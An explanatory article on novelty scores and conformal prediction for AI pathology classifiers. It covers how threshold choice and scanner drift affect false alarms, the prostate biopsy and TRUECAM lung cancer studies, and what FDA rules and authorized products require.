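To use a novelty score, a laboratory has to choose a threshold. A low threshold creates extra work for pathologists, and a high one lets unseen diseases through with a wrong label.

### Setting the threshold

A laboratory can set a threshold using only familiar slides. It scores a set of its own slides that the developers didn't train on, sorts the scores, and picks the value that 5% of them exceed. With 100 slides, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, but with 1,000 slides the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

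The threshold then stays fixed, but the scores can shift. A new scanner may shift them suddenly, and a new batch of dye or an aging solution may shift them gradually. Suppose the scores of familiar and unseen tissue follow bell curves of equal width. At first the detector flags 5% of familiar slides and misses 22.6% of unseen ones, as ZIO did with breast cancers from TCGA. The table shows what happens if a change in the laboratory shifts every score by the same amount.

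| Shift, in standard deviations | Familiar slides flagged | Unseen disease missed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2% | 40% |
| 0 | 5% | 23% |
| +0.3 | 9% | 15% |
| +0.6 | 15% | 9% |
| +1.1 | 29% | 3% |

A downward shift in the detector's scores is more dangerous than an upward one, because staff will probably notice many more alarms, but fewer alarms can look like an improvement. A scanner that blurs fine detail might cause a downward shift by making all tissue look more alike.

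### How many flags are right?

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 slides show an unseen disease. With the original threshold, the detector flags about 15 of them, along with 49 of the 980 familiar slides, so only 24% of the flagged slides show an unseen disease.

If a new scanner pushes 30% of familiar slides over the threshold, the detector raises 294 false alarms. If it still catches 15 unseen slides, 5% of its flags are right. Even if the shift helped it catch all 20, only 6% would be right. Pathologists would have to review almost a third of all slides, and after 19 false alarms in a row they might not look closely at the twentieth flag.

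The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unseen diseases are. If only two slides in 1,000 show such a disease, then with the original scanner about 3% of flags are correct.

False alarms also add up when a patient has several slides. A prostate examination often produces 12 biopsies. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of patients with only familiar tissue will have at least one flagged slide. Slides from one patient tend to resemble each other, so the real share would probably be lower.

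After a scanner change, the laboratory can rescan some old glass slides and set a new threshold. This brings the false alarm rate back to 5%, but it restores the old detection rate only if the scores of familiar and unseen tissue shifted equally. If the new scanner raised the familiar scores by 1.1 standard deviations and left those of the unseen tumor unchanged, the new threshold would catch about 36% of the unseen tumors instead of 77%. The laboratory couldn't easily measure this drop in detection because it has few or no examples of unseen disease.

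### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often a classifier gives a wrong answer by letting it give more than one label. It works with any classifier and needs a calibration set, which is a group of slides with known diagnoses that the developers kept out of training. For a new slide, the method tests each possible label in turn:

1. Compute how poorly the label fits, usually as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives it.
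2. Count how many of the n calibration slides with that label fit it equally poorly or worse.
3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the label's p-value.
4. Keep the label if its p-value is above the error rate that the laboratory tolerates.

Suppose a classifier gives a biopsy a 97% probability of being benign and a 3% probability of cancer. Four of the 99 cancers in the calibration set received a cancer probability of 3% or less, so the p-value for cancer is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. If the laboratory tolerates a 10% error rate, it can drop "cancer" and accept "benign". If it tolerates only 1%, both labels remain and the biopsy goes to a pathologist.

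The guarantee comes from ranking the new biopsy with the 99 calibration cancers by fit. If the new biopsy is a cancer from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 1% chance of fitting worst, and a 1% tolerance would wrongly rule out cancer only in that case.

This argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration slides and the new slide could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. A new scanner breaks exchangeability if it makes cancers fit their label less well. An unseen disease is a more basic problem because no set of available labels can contain the right one.

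### Prostate biopsies on a new scanner

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to a system that detects prostate cancer. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, calibrated it on another 837, and tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

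Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors on these biopsies. With conformal prediction set to tolerate a 0.1% error rate, it made one error and gave both labels to 175 biopsies (22%), which would go to a pathologist.

The calibration set contained 366 cancers, which is small for such a strict limit. With the formula above, the p-value could never fall below 1/367, or 0.27%, so "cancer" would always remain possible. Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as a plain proportion, without the added one, so it can reach zero. The guarantee for cancers is then about 99.7%, not 99.9%.

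To test a change of scanner, the team scanned 449 slides on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. They trained a system only on Aperio images and tested it on the Hamamatsu versions. The error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every setting. When the training and test images came from the same type of scanner, the guarantee held. The glass slides were the same, so the scanner must have caused the failure.

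The researchers also measured how many slides a hospital would need to discover such a problem. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare predictions on new slides with those on the calibration set. The test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 slides to detect the change at two hospitals where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

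A different mix of diagnoses could also trigger this alarm. Only 20% of the slides in the scanner test were benign, compared with 56% in the calibration set. But the same slides passed the test when the scanner matched, so the mix of diagnoses doesn't explain that result. The two tests at other hospitals had no such control.

### Unusual prostate tissue

Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies with rare kinds of cancer or with benign changes that resemble cancer. The system's training data included few or no such cases.

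| Tissue | Biopsies | One label, correct | Both labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign changes that resemble cancer | 108 | 0 | 106 | 2 |
| Rare types of cancer | 71 | 33 | 37 | 1 |

Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors on these biopsies. Sending 143 of the biopsies to a pathologist prevented most of those errors, but the system never gave a correct single answer on the benign changes.

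The method is less impressive as a novelty detector. It flagged 80% of the unusual biopsies but also 22% of the ordinary ones. If 20 of a clinic's 1,000 biopsies were unusual, it would flag 16 of them and about 216 ordinary ones, so about 7% of the flagged biopsies would be unusual.

Conformal prediction can also reject every label, which usually means that a slide is very different from the training data. This didn't happen for any of the 179 biopsies, which the system flagged because both labels, benign and cancer, seemed possible. One of the two was always correct, so the results show that the method handles difficult familiar cases well, but they don't show how it would treat a disease outside the label list.

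### How TRUECAM works

TRUECAM is the framework behind the simulated lung clinic in the first section, where non-cancerous tissue reached a cancer model by mistake. Zhang and colleagues published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. It checks whether a slide is within the model's scope before conformal prediction, so fewer slides that fit none of the model's labels reach that step.

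The first component is a distance-aware classifier of the kind that Meleti and Nirschl tested on blood cells and plaques. It computes the uncertainty of a patch as

u = τ · φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + τI)⁻¹ φ

where φ is the list of features that the final layer uses for the new patch, Φ contains the same features for all training patches, and τ is a small constant. With a single feature this becomes τφ² divided by the sum of the squared training features plus τ. For τ = 1 and φ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.01 if the squared training features add up to 99, and 1 if the feature was always zero in training.

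The second component removes uninformative patches. When the classifier is Inception-v3, a conventional network, the software sorts the training patches into three clusters by similarity. Two clusters each consist mainly of patches from one type of lung cancer. The software discards the third, mixed cluster, which removes 66.7% of the training patches. It then trains a new classifier on the rest and ignores any new patch that falls into the mixed cluster. According to Vanderbilt Health, the discarded regions can include normal and poorly stained tissue.

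This step raised accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA and by 8.1% on slides from CPTAC. Discarding the same number of patches at random made the classifier worse. But the software assigns every new patch to one of the three clusters, so it could put patches of an unseen tumor in the mixed cluster and discard them as uninformative.

The third component gives each patient a novelty score. Zhang and colleagues tried one version based on the uncertainty above and another based on low confidence, defined as 1 minus the average of the highest probabilities. In the main test, they used only the 20 patches with the lowest values, which look the most familiar. A few familiar patches can therefore hide an unseen tumor, as in the patch version of ZIO.

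Patients who pass this check go on to conformal prediction, which assigns each of them one or both of the two lung cancer labels. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on 100 patients from TCGA and tested it on 89 others. With Inception-v3 and a target of 95%, TRUECAM left the diagnosis undecided for about 15 patients and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than four.

### How many out-of-scope slides did TRUECAM catch?

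The out-of-scope set was 218 TCGA slides of normal lung tissue taken from near tumors. The table shows how well each score separated them from the lung cancers. In the last two rows, the foundation models UNI and CONCH replace Inception-v3.

| Network | Low confidence (AUROC) | Uncertainty (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| UNI | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| CONCH | 85.4% | 99.3% |

Which score worked better depended on the network. Zhang and colleagues used whichever had done best in this test for their later experiments, so those results are slightly optimistic.

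They then mixed equal numbers of lung cancers and normal slides and measured coverage, the share of cases in which the label set contains the right answer, against a target of 95%. Without the novelty check, coverage with Inception-v3 was 47.7%. With a threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides, coverage rose to 93.1%, but the check also rejected 13.1% of the lung cancers.

The 47.7% coverage is almost entirely due to the equal mix of in-scope and out-of-scope slides. Half of the slides had no correct label, so even a perfectly calibrated model would cover 95% of the in-scope half and none of the other, or 47.5% overall. If only 2% of slides were out of scope, coverage without any check would be about 93.1%, the same as TRUECAM achieved on the equal mix.

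The check would still prevent wrong diagnoses in such a clinic. If 20 of 1,000 slides were out of scope, it would catch 19 or 20 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 128 lung cancer slides, so about 13% of its flags would be correct.

TRUECAM uses conformal risk control to bring coverage back to 95%. It adjusts how readily the model gives both labels until coverage reaches that target on calibration data that include some out-of-scope slides. In the example above, 2 normal slides and 86.9 lung cancers pass for every 100 of each. Neither label is correct for the normal slides, so the model has to cover 97.2% of the lung cancers to reach 95% overall, which it does by giving more of them both labels. This raises average coverage but doesn't make the out-of-scope slides that passed the check any safer. A hospital would also need to know roughly how many out-of-scope slides to expect.

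With this adjustment, coverage stayed close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures. In the foundation model tests on TCGA, the thresholds rejected 13.0% of the lung cancers with UNI and 5.1% with CONCH.

Normal lung tissue is a realistic test, but slides of lung cancer usually contain some normal tissue too. The first network trained on every patch of those slides, so it had probably learned that normal lung appears with both labels, which would lead it to classify normal lung with low confidence. An unseen type of tumor might closely resemble one of the two cancers and get a confident label. The result is therefore good evidence that TRUECAM can recognize a slide with no tumor, but weak evidence that it can recognize an unseen type of tumor.

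In a March 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested TRUECAM on a more relevant set of 631 slides of cancers from other organs. They reported that it reliably detected these slides and kept its error rate the same as on lung cancers alone.

### TRUECAM on slides from elsewhere

The Inception-v3 classifier was trained only on TCGA and tested externally on CPTAC. But Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the conformal step on 100 CPTAC patients before testing it on the other 316, so the guarantee on CPTAC depended on 100 diagnosed patients from the new source. This is a reasonable requirement for a hospital, and probably a necessary one, given the results on the new scanner in the prostate study.

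The researchers also used the novelty score to reject CPTAC patients whose slides looked unlike the training data. At a threshold with a false positive rate of 20%, the classifier was more accurate on the remaining patients and left fewer of them undecided. All the CPTAC patients had one of the two lung cancers, so a correct label was available for every rejected patient. The score seems to have identified cases on which the classifier was less reliable, but Zhang and colleagues say the cause of the difference between the collections remains unclear.

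A third collection, from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, contained 3,123 slides. TRUECAM improved the foundation models in 15 of 16 comparisons there. However, the researchers trained these models on the hospital's own slides, so the experiment shows that the framework works when a hospital can retrain it, not that a finished detector works at a new hospital.

None of these experiments ranked normal lung slides against lung cancers from a different scanner, so they can't show which the detector would flag more often. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested how pathologists respond to the flags.

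### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates pathology software as a medical device. Its rule for programs that help pathologists reach a diagnosis appears in the eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*. The rule deals with unfamiliar slides mainly through labeling and testing:

- The label must name the type of specimen and any necessary equipment, such as the scanner.
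- The instructions must describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality, and the limits of the data behind it.
- The training data must include the variations in fixation and slide processing that the software is likely to meet.
- The manufacturer must measure how much results vary between scanners and between sites.
- Pathologists must still evaluate the slide in full.

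The rule doesn't mention a novelty score or require the software to recognize a disease outside its label list. Its testing requirements cover changes in stain and scanner much more directly than new tissue.

### Checks in approved products

By April 2026 the FDA had authorized seven algorithms that analyze whole-slide images, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). Public documents for three of them, all for prostate biopsies, describe checks on image quality, on who may use the software, and on which slides they may use it with.

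*Paige Prostate*, a page from the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's decision on a program authorized in 2021. The program labels a slide "suspicious" or "not suspicious" for cancer and marks the most suspicious spot. It has no separate result for an unfamiliar slide. Laboratory staff check image quality by following the scanner's instructions and the laboratory's own rules.

The program cleared 96.7% of benign slides from the hospital that had supplied its training data, but only 91.9% of those from 217 other sites. According to the document, the false alarms were due to blur, pen marks and other artifacts, and the difference between sites was due to slide preparation and more varied patients. The study of how pathologists used the program excluded slides with blur, folds or other artifacts that made them hard to interpret, so it provides little evidence about how the program affects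 decisions on such slides.

Galen Second Read rechecks biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. The FDA's clearance letter (2025) describes two automatic checks, one for the amount of tissue and one for the amount of blur. If both values fall within preset ranges, the software computes a cancer score. A sharp image with enough tissue would pass both checks even if it showed an unfamiliar disease.

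The approval covers one scanner model, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. In the precision study, results were similar on three machines of this model, and the software classified 84% to 87% of the negative slides correctly on each. This shows that the software performs similarly on different machines of the same model, but it does not show how the software would perform on another manufacturer's scanner.

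False alarms also add up across each patient's slides. Galen Second Read, which flags suspected cancer rather than novelty, correctly left 91.6% of negative slides unflagged, but only 46.9% of patients without cancer had no flagged slides.

ArteraAI Prostate estimates a patient's risk that the cancer will spread or cause death. According to the FDA's summary, people are responsible for keeping unsuitable slides out. A pathologist must already have diagnosed prostate cancer, and someone has to verify that the image isn't blurry, has no defects and includes all the tissue. The pathologist confirms that the slide contains cancer before releasing the report.

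The approval of ArteraAI Prostate also lets the manufacturer qualify other FDA-cleared scanners by following a test procedure agreed on in advance. A novelty detector could go through the same kind of procedure, with a new threshold for each scanner.

Little is public about whether any approved pathology product also computes a novelty score for tissue.
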